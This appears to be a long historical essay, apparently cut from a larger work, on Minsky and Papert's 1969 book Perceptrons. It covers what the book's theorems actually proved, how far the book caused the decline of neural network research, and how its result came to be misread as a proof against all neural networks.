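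3. After enough layers, the output unit compares the number of marked points with the number of black points. If the two are equal, the figure is connected.

On a retina of n points, this takes at most about n layers of n units. For a 100 by 100 retina, that is about 100 million units, only twice the number of features in the single-layer test for convexity, which counted as one of the perceptron's successes. The network in effect carries out a serial procedure one layer at a time, which fits Minsky and Papert's view that connectedness is serial by nature. It also shows that a task that needs a huge number of units in a Gamba machine doesn't necessarily need as many in other networks. But this network's weights are set by hand, and nobody in 1969 had a practical way to train a network like it.

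### The "sterile" passage

In section 13.2 of the book, Minsky and Papert addressed whether they had considered perceptrons with many layers. They answered that, beyond the machines already discussed, they had found no really interesting class of multilayer machine, or at least none whose principles had much relation to those of the perceptron. They then gave students three points to consider, which Quotewise also reproduces.

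Minsky and Papert first noted that a network with loops, in which a unit's output can return to its own input, raises all the questions of the general theory of automata (abstract machines with internal states).

Minsky and Papert then observed that if a network has no loops and every layer is limited in order, whatever it computes has finite order too. If no unit may take more than k inputs, a first-layer unit depends on at most k points, a second-layer unit on at most k², and so on. A fixed number of layers therefore puts a fixed ceiling on the order, and connectedness exceeds it once the retina is large enough. The theorem does limit multilayer networks, but only sparsely wired ones of fixed depth. If the depth may grow with the retina, a network can compute parity by applying XOR to pairs of points, then to pairs of the results, and so on. Five rounds are enough for 20 points.

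Minsky and Papert wrote that if the only restriction on a network is the absence of loops, "the monster of vacuous generality once more raises its head." Such networks can compute everything, so there are no limits for a theory to describe.

Minsky and Papert listed the perceptron's linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as a kind of parallel computation as the features that had made it worth studying. They saw no reason to suppose that any of these virtues would carry over to many layers. Their "intuitive judgment" was "that the extension is sterile", but in the same sentence they called it "an important research problem to elucidate (or reject)" this judgment. They added that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem", or a profound reason why nobody had found an interesting learning theorem for multilayer machines.

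Quoting only half of that sentence distorts it. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, announced an article on the phrase by quoting the words about sterility without the research problem, and called them the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. In the standard history of connectionism, as Berkeley summarises it, sterility is a conclusion that Minsky and Papert drew from their analysis, but they had offered it as an intuition that further work might overturn. A defender who cites only the research problem also misleads, since Minsky and Papert made it clear that they expected the research to support their intuition.

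The meaning of "sterile" is also in some doubt. The surrounding sentences are about which machines are interesting and worth studying, and about generality that leaves nothing to prove. Read that way, "sterile" mainly meant that the extension would yield little theory, which is different from predicting that multilayer networks would fail at practical tasks. But I don't think the two can be separated completely, because the 1971 remark is plainly about what the machines can do.

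### The tone of the introduction

Readers who never reached the last chapter would have formed their impression from the introduction, which is harsher than the theorems require. Minsky and Papert wrote there that most of the writing on perceptrons was "without scientific value", and that they would not usually name the works they criticised. They said they felt "a somewhat therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a "holistic" or "Gestalt" misconception before it could trouble engineering and AI as it had troubled biology and psychology. Gestalt psychologists emphasised that people perceive whole patterns, which do not reduce in any simple way to their parts. Minsky and Papert were worried about a mystique around networks that supposedly store what they learn throughout their structure.

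Minsky and Papert suspected that when a perceptron succeeded, a relatively small part of the network was usually responsible, rather than any global, distributed activity. They reported that larger machines and longer running times did not usually help much. These are judgments about a decade of other people's experiments, and the theorems don't establish them. The judgments are also hard to check, because Minsky and Papert didn't name most of the work they criticised.

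Much of the same introduction doesn't fit a hostile reading. In it, Minsky and Papert defended the early romanticism of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They thought the solemn experts who had complained about exaggerated claims were, on balance, more wrong than the enthusiasts. They replied "Exactly the contrary!" to anyone who might conclude that they opposed machines that learn.

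Minsky and Papert wrote that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure." They said adjusting weights worked in computer scientist Arthur Samuel's checkers program because its features were reasonably matched to the game. They were criticizing the use of a near-universal perceptron on a high-order problem without features chosen for that problem. They also considered the objection that people seem to be universal learners. They answered that human brains have far more structure than a perceptron, that human culture supplies a kind of program, and that even so, a child takes years to become a general learner.

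This position left room for research on learning, though Minsky and Papert did not make it their own priority. In the 1971 report, they said that their laboratory had avoided experiments with learning systems that seemed theoretically unsound, but had still studied such systems in theory. They believed that "learning itself was not the real problem" and that a machine first needed better ways of building and using descriptions, which was the programme of symbolic AI.

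### From the theorems to a general verdict

The theorems about a single layer do not imply that neural networks cannot work. That conclusion requires several more premises, and Minsky and Papert supported some of them much better than others.

- *The hard predicates are typical of the tasks that matter.* They argued for this in part. They described connectedness as a complicated visual concept that only the most advanced animals can grasp, and believed that their examples of impractically large weights were "typical rather than exceptional". But they proved nothing about faces, speech or handwriting, and they found that several geometrical properties have low order.
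- *A machine that makes occasional mistakes has failed.* The theorems assume perfect accuracy, but Minsky and Papert did not argue that a useful machine needs it. They allowed that accepting some "blur" could keep the cost of low-order predicates within bounds, and thought that high-order ones were usually a different matter.
- *Further layers do not reduce the cost enough.* Their own construction refutes this for parity. For connectedness, they had a conjecture about two layers of threshold units and a proof about sparse networks of fixed depth. For everything else, they had the judgment about sterility.
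- *Nobody will find an efficient way to train several layers.* They pointed out that no interesting learning theorem existed for such machines, and expressly left open that someone might discover one.
- *Loops do not help.* They never argued for this. They acknowledged that loops open up the whole theory of automata, and set such networks aside.
- *Designers will not give the network a structure suited to its task.* This describes the randomly wired machines they criticised. They recommended the opposite practice, so it was never meant to cover networks in general.

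The premise about training matters most. Networks of threshold units can compute any predicate, so a sceptic who grants that some useful predicates need only a moderate number of units must argue that nobody can find the right weights. By 1969 the evidence for that claim was a record of disappointing attempts, including Rosenblatt's random procedure. Those attempts were a good reason to doubt the methods then available, but they were much weaker evidence about untried methods, and Minsky and Papert offered no theorem showing that those would fail too.

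## Did the book cause the decline of neural network research?

Most of the researchers who had tried to train networks with several layers gave up before the book came out. Three American projects built the main learning machines of the period: Rosenblatt's at Cornell, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University, and Charles Rosen's at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Widrow's and Rosen's groups both turned to other work around 1965 and 1966, so the book's publication can't have been the reason. Minsky and Papert might still have been, because Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s.

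The main dates are these:

- 1960: The US Army begins to fund SRI's project. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff publish a learning rule of their own.
- 1961: Minsky writes that randomly wired perceptrons can probably never recognise figures made of two separate parts.
- 1962: Rosenblatt lists his fifteen open problems. Widrow reports small experiments with two trained layers.
- 1963: Papert joins Minsky at MIT, and they start to work out the limits of perceptrons together.
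- 1965–66: Widrow's group moves into signal processing. SRI's Army contract ends in January 1966, and the group there moves into robotics.
- 1966: Minsky and Papert present their results and circulate preprints.
- 1967: Their first proofs appear in print.
- 1969: *Perceptrons* comes out.
- 1971: Rosenblatt dies in a boating accident on his 43rd birthday.

### Three machines with one trained layer

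Widrow's basic unit, the adaline, was a threshold unit like Rosenblatt's with a different learning rule. Rosenblatt's rule is based only on whether the final yes-or-no answer was right. Widrow and Hoff's rule, least mean squares (LMS), compares the right answer t with the weighted sum s before the threshold is applied. It then changes each weight by η(t − s) times the weight's input, where η sets the step size. The sum varies smoothly with the weights, so the rule can follow the slope of the squared error downhill.

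A single adaline has the same limits as any other threshold unit, so the group combined several into a "madaline", whose output was decided by majority vote. Suppose a madaline has five adalines, the correct output is yes, and three adalines output no. The training procedure would correct only the one of those three whose sum was nearest to a yes, which changed the majority while altering the machine as little as possible. The largest madaline had 1,000 trained weights.

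This procedure works because the vote is fixed, so one more yes always moves the result toward yes. This isn't always true if training can also change the weight of each vote. An adaline whose vote has a negative weight moves the result toward yes by outputting no, and training could correct either its output or its weight. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure for this case, which adjusted the first layer and changed the second only if no change to the first would correct the error. It worked in small experiments, such as one with three adalines feeding a fourth, but he had no guarantee that it would work in general, and his attempts with larger networks did not produce one. He told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that this was the main reason he stopped.

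Widrow also had a more promising field to move into. A single adaline without its threshold made an excellent adaptive antenna, which learned to ignore a jamming signal from any direction. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to clean up data sent over telephone lines and to cancel echoes, and the LMS rule later went into ordinary modems. Widrow said he was choosing between something that worked and something that kept frustrating him.

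He dated the switch to "about 1965 or 1966", when he remembered Hoff leaving for the chip maker Intel, but Intel was not founded until 1968. His date for the switch is still probably about right, because the group's paper on adaptive antennas came out in 1967 and the work for it must have begun earlier.

The SRI project began after Rosenblatt turned up uninvited around 1959, looking for engineers who could build a better device for storing weights. Its machine, MINOS II, viewed each picture through 100 fixed photographic masks, each of which tested for one feature. The masks produced 100 yes-or-no signals, which went through 6,600 trained weights to 66 threshold units. Those units voted in groups, much as in a madaline. A later version used 1,024 lenses so that each mask could appear in about ten positions and orientations. This let the designers build in the tolerance to shifts and rotations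 that the machine couldn't learn.

In one test, MINOS II had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 kinds. Each kind appeared on five slides, slightly shifted or rotated. After 75 rounds of training, the machine still got about five of the 75 slides wrong per round, or roughly 7 per cent, though these were the same slides it was training on. A projector fault then ended the test. Olazaran found SRI's reports too incomplete to show how well the machine worked, and the interrupted test doesn't show this either.

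The SRI researchers said that technical problems stopped them. Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, wrote in a 1965 book that there were no efficient rules for training every layer of a layered machine. Rosen recalled that everybody knew of the problem, and that each small improvement took more effort than the last. When the Army's money ran out, the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. With money from ARPA, they then built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own movements.

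Rosenblatt kept working on neural networks. His last big machine was Tobermory, named after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. Richard O'Brien, who headed the biology division at Cornell, remembered it filling a large room. Rosenblatt hoped the machine would one day see a mouse, hear it squeak and say aloud what it was. Tobermory had 12,000 trained weights, nearly twice as many as MINOS II, but all of them were in the last layer. In the same years, Rosenblatt ran experiments on whether memories could be transferred between rats and worked on a way to detect planets around other stars.

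Three groups had discovered, without needing a theorem about connectedness, that they couldn't train a second layer. They had used different hardware and different learning rules, and only Rosenblatt had insisted on random wiring, which Widrow told him served no purpose.

### The money

The funding is harder to reconstruct. Rosenblatt and his colleague David Block had both died by the time anyone studied it. Olazaran relied mainly on two officials of the Office of Naval Research: Marshall Yovits, who had backed Rosenblatt in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and Marvin Denicoff, who worked there from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s.

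Denicoff said that in the 1960s his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Rosenblatt never got money on ARPA's scale. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt was doing something close to traditional science and couldn't promise large practical benefits. He was also certain that Rosenblatt had tried and failed to attract more money "well before" the book appeared.

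Yovits added that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. But Yovits doubted that more money would have helped, since the components for a really large machine did not yet exist. He recalled that researchers had begun to lose interest. He complained that people at MIT had disparaged Rosenblatt, and the Navy for supporting him, but he didn't name this as the reason the support ended.

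O'Brien gave a different account at a tribute to Rosenblatt in July 1971. He said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, which then "melted like summer snow". He blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the 1970 Pentagon budget that limited the department to research with direct military relevance. His figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's, unless several agencies were paying at once, and a memorial speech is a poor source for sums of money. If O'Brien was right about the timing, though, the worst of the losses came just after the book appeared, when the amendment and the book could both have had an effect, so the timing cannot separate their effects.

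Research funding had already been tightening for some years by then. American spending on science rose very fast after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but the growth slowed from about 1965, and the military agencies increasingly asked for applications. This made funding harder to get for a researcher with a room-sized machine and no product. It doesn't explain why symbolic AI got so much more of the same budget.

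ARPA was largely responsible for the decline. The agency had set up its favoured AI centres in the early 1960s, when Minsky and Papert had barely begun to work together. Perceptrons evidently had a poor reputation there well before the book appeared in 1969. Rosen said that he needed up to two years to persuade the agency to back the robot project, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew his group's background. Jon Guice later studied ARPA's part in the dispute in *Controversy and the State* (1998).

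Minsky and Papert wanted to influence where the money went, and they were well placed to do so. Minsky told Olazaran that he and Papert set out to work out the theory when neural network researchers were trying to get funds for bigger machines although they seemed to be making no progress. Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" in the energy behind the research, and that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing funds and effort wasted on misleading applications. But there is no known case of an official turning down a neural network proposal because of something Minsky or Papert had said or written, and neither of the Navy officials described one.

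### Olazaran's explanation

Olazaran's 1991 thesis is still the fullest attempt to explain the decline from the testimony of people who lived through it. He interviewed some of them in the United States in the autumn of 1989 and wrote to others. His framework came from the sociology of science, particularly the work of Harry Collins and Bruno Latour. Collins held that scientists can in principle always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone never forces a dispute to end. In practice, disputes end when one side gathers so many allies, so much money and so many students that the other can no longer make itself heard. Afterwards, people see the winning interpretation as what the evidence had shown all along.

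Block's 1970 review of the book, which Olazaran treats as the Rosenblatt camp's official reply, shows that the results were open to interpretation. Block didn't dispute the proofs, but he pointed out that people are also bad at parity and connectedness. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots, and the book's cover carried two patterns, one connected and one not, that were almost impossible to tell apart by eye. An engineer might therefore see these limits as a defect, while Rosenblatt, who wanted a model of human perception, could count them in his favour. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the finished structure, and he listed recent work on networks with more layers and with feedback.

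His reply had little effect because, according to Olazaran, hardly anyone was left to take it up. Widrow thought that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that their results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated machines he had been studying. But he had failed to train those machines and had no wish to go back to them. The SRI group now worked on symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt was isolated and short of money.

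Symbolic AI researchers had their own reasons to want the matter settled. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, their influential 1963 collection, because they considered progress in that line "barely discernible". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. Symbolic AI also benefited from digital computers, which became faster and cheaper every year. Symbolic programs ran on them naturally, while the early neural networks stored their weights in motor-driven resistors, plating baths and magnetic cores.

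Olazaran thought that the crisis was well under way by the mid-1960s, and that the book was "the final 'push'" that closed a dispute already going against Rosenblatt. His later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996), took the argument further. The "official history" is the story that Minsky and Papert had shown progress in neural networks to be impossible, so researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran argued that this story was a product of symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy. Neural networks revived in the late 1980s and people then rewrote the story, and he took this as further evidence that the original results had never required that interpretation.

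Olazaran's theory is weakest in how it treats technical reasons. He holds that one side's superiority can't explain how a dispute ends, because scientists decide which side was superior only by ending the dispute. That is persuasive about how outsiders came to read the theorems, but it fits the departures of Widrow and the SRI group much less well. Both had set out to train a second layer, and both knew they had failed by their own standards, whatever anyone at MIT thought. Olazaran reports these failures at length and calls the training problem one of the field's most worrying, so his evidence is better than his theory here. The revival is also ambiguous as evidence, because by then researchers had a working method for training several layers as well as a new way of reading the old proofs.

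### The witnesses and their stakes

Anderson and Rosenfeld's *Talking Nets* is a second collection of testimony, made up of interviews with people who shaped the field. The interviewees disagree about *Perceptrons*, and nearly all of them had something to gain from one version of the story or another.

| Witness | Cause of the decline | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Bernard Widrow | Nobody could train several layers, and he had left before the book | Had failed at the problem himself, and was a leading figure again after the revival |
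| Charles Rosen | Money and progress ran out, and Minsky "knocked the hell out of" the work | Led a project that he says Minsky thought a waste of time |
| Michael Arbib | The field had largely emptied before 1969 | Worked on theories of the brain throughout, so his own subject had not died |
| Jack Cowan | Minsky and Papert's talks and preprints had already discouraged people | Also stayed with the mathematics of nervous systems |
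| Robert Hecht-Nielsen | The book, together with lobbying by its authors | Later co-founded a company that sold neural networks |
| Stephen Grossberg | Minsky and Papert's hostility held the field back through the 1970s | Felt that they had ignored his own early discoveries |
| Marvin Minsky | In 1981, the book; later, the machines' own limits | Could take credit in 1981, and risked blame after the revival |

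Hecht-Nielsen makes the most serious charge but has the least direct evidence, because he was still a student when the groups broke up. Papert's admission about funding makes the charge more believable as an account of what he and Minsky wanted. But Hecht-Nielsen was also a businessman in the revived field, and a history in which rivals had suppressed a good idea was obviously useful to him. Igor Aleksander, who also worked on neural networks, complained in his review of the volume, *Pioneering brain workers*, that some of the interviewees exaggerated what the field had achieved. People who overrate a field's achievements may well blame outsiders for the years in which it achieved little.

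Widrow's evidence counts for more, partly because he described his own failure when he could have blamed Minsky. The same interviewers spoke to Arbib in September 1993. In *Interview with Michael A. Arbib* (1993), he agreed with Widrow about the order of events, though he had not been running any of the projects that closed.

Cowan's version only partly reconciles the two camps. Minsky and Papert could have done the damage before the book was in print, but by the time they presented their results in 1966, Widrow's group and SRI were already leaving the field. Any earlier influence must have come from Minsky alone, through his 1961 paper and his public arguments with Rosenblatt, which people remembered as entertaining to watch.

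If that influence mattered anywhere, it was most likely at SRI. Richard Duda, who worked there, told Olazaran that Minsky had consulted for the institute a couple of times and knew MINOS well. Olazaran thought Minsky probably had a good deal to do with the group's change of direction. Rosen's remark about Minsky also suggests this, but Rosen and Nilsson gave money, slowing progress and the appeal of the new work as their reasons for stopping. The research may have been unpromising for other reasons, with Minsky's arguments only making it look worse.

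Minsky's account changed after interest in neural networks returned. In 1981, when few people in AI took them seriously, he told *The New Yorker* that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those." He joked that the book was too good, because it had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do. After neural networks had returned, he told Olazaran that people were already worried by 1965 and that the perceptron project at SRI was dead by the middle of the decade. Both statements can be true, because papers may keep appearing for years after the main projects have closed. His numbers deserve little trust, though, since he spoke to Olazaran of perhaps thousands of projects, while the book had put the number of groups at perhaps a hundred. Papert at least acknowledged, in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the site Daily Papert, that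 he did not come to the subject "as a neutral observer".

### After 1969

If the book had a large effect of its own, it was probably on people who had not yet entered the field. A graduate student choosing a subject in 1970 had no failed machine of their own to learn from, and could easily take the book's reputation as a reason to choose something else. Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote that everyone who managed to work on neural networks in those years could attest to the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's opposition. He was well placed to observe those effects, but he was not a friend of Minsky and Papert and is not an impartial witness. The most important testimony would come from the students who stayed away, but a collection of interviews with neural network pioneers naturally doesn't include them.

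Research on neural networks did continue. In Europe, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how connections in the brain form orderly maps, and Teuvo Kohonen studied networks that retrieve a memory from part of its content. Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari worked in Japan. In the United States, Grossberg, James Anderson, Leon Cooper, Arbib and Cowan carried on, mostly on work closer to psychology and neuroscience than to AI. When James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government's Science Research Council in 1973, he gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI.

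Neural network research shrank most where it had been competing directly with symbolic AI for money and computers. If the proofs had been enough to end the research, it should have ended everywhere, including in Europe and Japan. This comparison favours Olazaran's emphasis on institutions, but it isn't a clean test, because many of the researchers who carried on were trying to explain the brain. As Block had argued, a proof that a simple network can't recognise connectedness is much less damaging for that purpose.

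The evidence supports only a rough division of responsibility. The printed book can't have caused any of the decline up to 1966, which affected two of the three main American projects. Minsky's earlier campaign may have caused some of it, most plausibly at SRI, but the failure to train a second layer accounts for most of what the participants described. By Denicoff's account, Rosenblatt's project lost its chance of large-scale funding before 1969. The book could have contributed more to the long slump in American AI in the 1970s, but its publication coincided with the Mansfield Amendment, and Rosenblatt died soon afterward. Estimating what percentage the book contributed would require annual counts of grants, proposals and new doctoral students for each country, which the interviews can't supply.

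Even without the book, a student who took up neural networks in 1970 would have found no good way to train a second layer, few American groups to join and little money from ARPA. But the student would have had less reason to believe that somebody had proved the whole idea wrong.

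## How did a result about one layer become a proof about all neural networks?

The first reviewers of *Perceptrons* did not treat it as a proof against neural networks in general. Allen Newell, a founder of symbolic AI, had more reason than most to welcome such a proof. His August 1969 review in *Science* began "This is a great book", but its title, "A Step toward the Understanding of Information Processes", suggests that the book opened a subject more than it closed one. That November, Michael Arbib wrote that people had widely hailed the book as an exciting new chapter in the theory of pattern recognition.

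In 1971 the psychologist Earl Hunt noted that people also find exclusive or (XOR) difficult in experiments where they have to work out a rule from examples. If so, trouble with XOR hardly disqualifies a machine as a model of the mind. A mathematician who reviewed the book in 1972 concluded that the perceptron was not the universal method some had hoped for. He added that nobody had discovered a law, comparable to those of thermodynamics, that would rule out a simply describable machine as intelligent as a person.

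In his 1970 review of the book, David Block praised Minsky and Papert's "mathematical virtuosity" but objected that they had studied "a severely limited class of machines from a viewpoint quite alien to Rosenblatt's". He therefore thought the title "seriously misleading to the naive reader" who wanted to learn about perceptrons in general. The passage ends with a joke in which a mohel, the man who performs a Jewish circumcision, throws the baby into the furnace, hands the father the foreskin and remarks that it will never amount to much. The blog post *Minsky & Papert’s “Perceptrons”* (2017) reproduces the passage.

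### One name for two kinds of machine

Block had a personal reason to care what "perceptron" meant. Block, Knight and Rosenblatt (1962) had written about a perceptron with four layers of units, and called the ordinary design, with its single trained layer, a "simple three-layer perceptron". Rosenblatt (1962) had used "perceptron" for a whole family of brain models, including machines with more layers, machines with feedback loops and pairs of perceptrons connected to each other.

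Minsky and Papert kept the name perceptron, "in recognition of the pioneer work of Frank Rosenblatt", but gave it to a much smaller class of networks. Anyone who read their definition could see what it left out, and they expected their readers to look at it. In the introduction, they wrote that they had in mind specialists in pattern recognition, learning machines and threshold logic; people who enjoy abstract mathematics; and a third, less clearly defined audience.

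"No perceptron of bounded order can recognise connectedness" is a theorem about Minsky and Papert's class of perceptrons. A reader who heard only the conclusion could miss that limit. Without "of bounded order", the theorem becomes "perceptrons cannot recognise connectedness", which is false in Rosenblatt's sense of the word. Because the perceptron was the neural network that had been in the newspapers, it was then easy to replace "perceptrons" with "neural networks".

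Minsky and Papert could distinguish the two kinds of machine when they wanted to. *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972), the laboratory memo version of their 1971 report for Project MAC, lists the schemes they had studied in the book, from the simplest to the most complicated. The ordinary perceptron and the Gamba perceptron, which has two layers of threshold units, are separate items on the list. But in the same report they told their sponsors, without proof, that the Gamba perceptron could do little more than a weak version of the ordinary one.

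### What the textbooks left out

General books on AI passed on very little of this. Wooldridge (2022), a computer scientist, checked the AI books on his own shelves. He found that the oldest, Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), discusses how brains give rise to minds without mentioning perceptrons, Rosenblatt or the 1969 book. The third volume of the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (1982) covers perceptrons under pattern recognition, but its material on vision and learning is mostly about symbolic methods. Elaine Rich's *Artificial Intelligence* (1983), which Wooldridge thinks was the first really widely adopted AI textbook, has one paragraph on perceptrons. Rich dismissed them as never having had any success.

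Rich's complaint was about results, and none of these books, as Wooldridge describes them, bases its case on a theorem. Neither do two books from the following decade. In 1993 Matthew Ginsberg objected that neural networks had no explicit, declarative knowledge and would be in serious trouble if they needed 10¹² threshold units. In the first edition of their standard textbook (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig explained multilayer networks and backpropagation properly but did not consider the networks of the time a suitable basis for AI. Students could evidently learn to think little of neural networks without being told of any proof against them.

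The books on Wooldridge's shelf show how little a student of the early 1980s would have found to correct the belief in a general proof. A single paragraph on perceptrons is too short to explain the difference between one trained layer and two. But one man's shelf is a small sample, and this one has nothing from the ten years after *Perceptrons*, when the belief presumably took hold.

### Why XOR became the emblem

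The theorems returned to prominence when neural networks did. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), edited by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, was the main text of the revival. In it, Rumelhart and his colleagues wrote that Minsky and Papert's "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced". That wording was reasonable because it disputed a judgment without claiming that any theorem was false.

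One of their demonstrations was a small network that learned XOR. This was a sensible way to show off a method of training several layers, because the task has only four possible inputs and a single threshold unit can't do it. Papert later noticed how symbolic the example was. Believers could cite it as something a single layer can't learn, but doubters could point out that the network needed 2,232 presentations, or about 558 for each of the four inputs.

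The 1969 book is now often reduced to XOR, which is a poor summary of it. An online exhibit at Lehigh University's library that includes the book gives XOR as the main example of what Minsky and Papert found wrong with Rosenblatt's design, and does not mention connectedness. A 2018 survey of deep learning by Md Zahangir Alom and colleagues has one line in a timeline, which says that Minsky and Papert showed the perceptron's limitations and killed neural network research for a decade. The shortest classroom version is that they proved neural networks can't do XOR and everybody then gave up on the field.

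The limit was already known in 1969. Engineers had spent years studying which logical functions a single threshold unit can compute and how to build the others from several units, and a textbook on the subject, *Threshold Logic*, came out in 1965. Minsky and Papert treated the point as an exercise. In the 1972 memo, they described a scheme that compares inputs in pairs and outputs yes only if the two members of every pair match, and they told readers to convince themselves that no linear threshold unit can do this. With one pair, the task is XOR with the answers reversed.

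Researchers had also known since 1943 that adding more units removes the limit. Even one trained layer is enough if some feature depends on both points, and the features in Rosenblatt's hardware could take input from many more than two. According to Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020), an essay on the machine's history, each association unit in the Mark I took signals from up to 40 of the 400 photocells. A lit photocell sent 24 volts, and a unit's threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 100 volts. Suppose two photocells both excite a unit with a threshold of 36 volts, and all the others are dark. One lit cell gives 24 volts and leaves the unit off, while two give 48 volts and switch it on, so the unit provides the "both points are on" feature that makes XOR possible.

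If every unit had all 40 connections and the wiring was random, about five of the 512 units would have been connected to both photocells in any given pair. Whether one of those five had suitable connections and a suitable threshold depended on chance, but no theorem ruled it out.

So the XOR story changes Minsky and Papert's result in two ways. It narrows the premise to a perceptron whose features each depend on a single point, which is a weaker machine than the one they analysed, and it extends the conclusion to every neural network. It leaves out the book's original contribution, an analysis of how fast the resources needed for a task grow with the size of the retina, even when each feature can compute any function of a limited number of points.

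### Corrections that repeat the mistake

Some teachers today know that the story is wrong and try to correct it. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of an online university course, has a table that compares what Minsky and Papert proved with what people believed. For example, it lists the theorem that a single layer can't compute XOR next to the belief that neural networks can't. But the chapter calls everything in the "proved" column a theorem, including the entry that nobody in 1969 knew an efficient way to train several layers. That entry describes the state of research at the time, and calling it a theorem repeats, on a small scale, the confusion that the table is meant to clear up.

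Other errors in the chapter make perceptrons look weaker than they were. The chapter says that the order of convexity grows with the retina, although Minsky and Papert showed that three points at a time are enough. It also says, wrongly, that each feature in Rosenblatt's machine looks at only one point. Finally, it explains the difficulty of parity by claiming that inputs with the same number of black points can differ in parity, which is impossible because parity depends only on that number.

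*Kernelled Connections* likewise sets out to correct the legend, and it rightly insists that the book never showed that multilayer networks fail at XOR. But it credits Minsky and Papert with showing that perceptrons have trouble with subtle contrasts of colour and light, although the retina in the book has only black and white points. The idea about colour probably came from the cover of the 1972 edition, which has a purple pattern on a red background that makes it hard to see whether the pattern is in one piece.

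### Papert's Snow White

In his essay "One AI or Many?" (1988, on the site Daily Papert), Papert explained how people had come to misread the book by telling the history as a fairy tale about two sisters. The natural sister builds models of the mind from idealised neurons, and the artificial sister builds them from computer programs. They get on well until a rich monarch arrives, Lord DARPA (the later name of ARPA). The artificial sister wants his money for herself, so she sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her rival and bring back the heart. They return with *Perceptrons*, but the heart they show the world belongs to a pig.

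Papert was mocking a story that he thought connectionists liked to tell about themselves, but he accepted part of it. He wrote that the book had been misleading "in its suggestion that this class of nets was the heart of connectionism". Block had made nearly the same complaint about Papert and Minsky in 1970.

He also pointed to the culture of AI, where he thought researchers of every school were looking for one mechanism that could produce all forms of intelligence. He traced this partly to the ambition of building a mind, partly to the mathematicians who founded the field, and partly to money, since sponsors wanted to hear that a project would have benefits beyond its immediate product. Minsky and Papert had moved from asking whether perceptrons were good to asking which tasks they were good for. He said more than half of the book reports things perceptrons can do, some of them surprising.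 But people who judged a mechanism as simply good or bad had no use for an answer that varied from task to task, and they took the book as proof that neural nets were "universally bad".

This explanation is persuasive partly because it accounts for why the negative theorems outlived the positive ones. When the question is whether a mechanism can do everything, one failure settles it, but no number of successes can. Papert also pointed out that connectionists had the same habit, since they treated a network that had learned XOR as evidence about the mind in general. He acknowledged that he and Minsky had helped create the culture he was describing.

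This explanation is still convenient for an author because it puts most of the blame on readers, and the 1969 text makes it hard to accept in full. Minsky and Papert had dismissed most of the writing on perceptrons as scientifically worthless, judged the extension to many layers "sterile", and warned that many of the favourable results were little more than tricks. Readers correctly understood that Minsky and Papert had a low opinion of neural networks, but mistook that opinion for something they had proved.

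The computer scientist Jordan Pollack was less forgiving in *No Harm Intended* (1989), his review of the expanded 1988 edition. In that edition, Minsky and Papert blamed the decline on the machines' own problems, not on the book. Pollack replied that the community had taken a small proof, that local detectors can't detect a global property such as parity, as a rather successful attempt to bury the whole idea. His complaint is partly about the readers who took the proof that way. But the word "attempt" also refers to what Minsky and Papert appeared to want, and Papert admitted that there was hostility behind the work, so it is hard to call that appearance baseless.

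Minsky was still applying the result too broadly four decades later. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in January 2011, he said that he and Papert had proved their limits "for certain neural networks". But he then said that a machine needs internal loops to count the objects in a picture, and that passing signals from layer to layer isn't enough. He called the claim that a new way of training had overcome the problem a "false rumor", and complained that it had stopped people from studying the limits of networks "with many layers, but without loops".

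On a retina of fixed size, a network without loops can count objects if it has enough units. Minsky's claim holds only under restrictions he didn't mention, such as a fixed number of layers and few connections per unit while the retina keeps growing. He was 83 and speaking informally, so it would be unfair to hold him to every word. But the interview shows that Minsky himself, and not only careless readers, sometimes dropped the conditions.

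### At second hand

Minsky compared *Perceptrons* to the *Necronomicon*, the imaginary book in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories that many people have heard of and few have read. Teuvo Kohonen remembered being told that the area was dead. Someone who hears only that doesn't learn which layer, kind of feature or task the theorem concerns. To find out whether it applies to the network they have in mind, they would have to read a book of difficult mathematics about a supposedly finished subject. Kohonen carried on, but he already had a research programme.

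The sociologist Trevor Pinch called this way of talking the "official-history mode". *Kernelled Connections* explains his view that scientists working on a disputed result treat it as open and argue about its details. Those for whom it is no longer a practical concern give it a fixed meaning and use it simply to explain how the field got where it is. Olazaran took his phrase "official history" from this distinction.

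The double meaning of "perceptron" is the best-documented of the causes that turned a result about one layer into a general verdict. Both definitions are in print, Block warned about the confusion within about a year, and Papert later conceded the main point. These documents can't show how many people the word misled.

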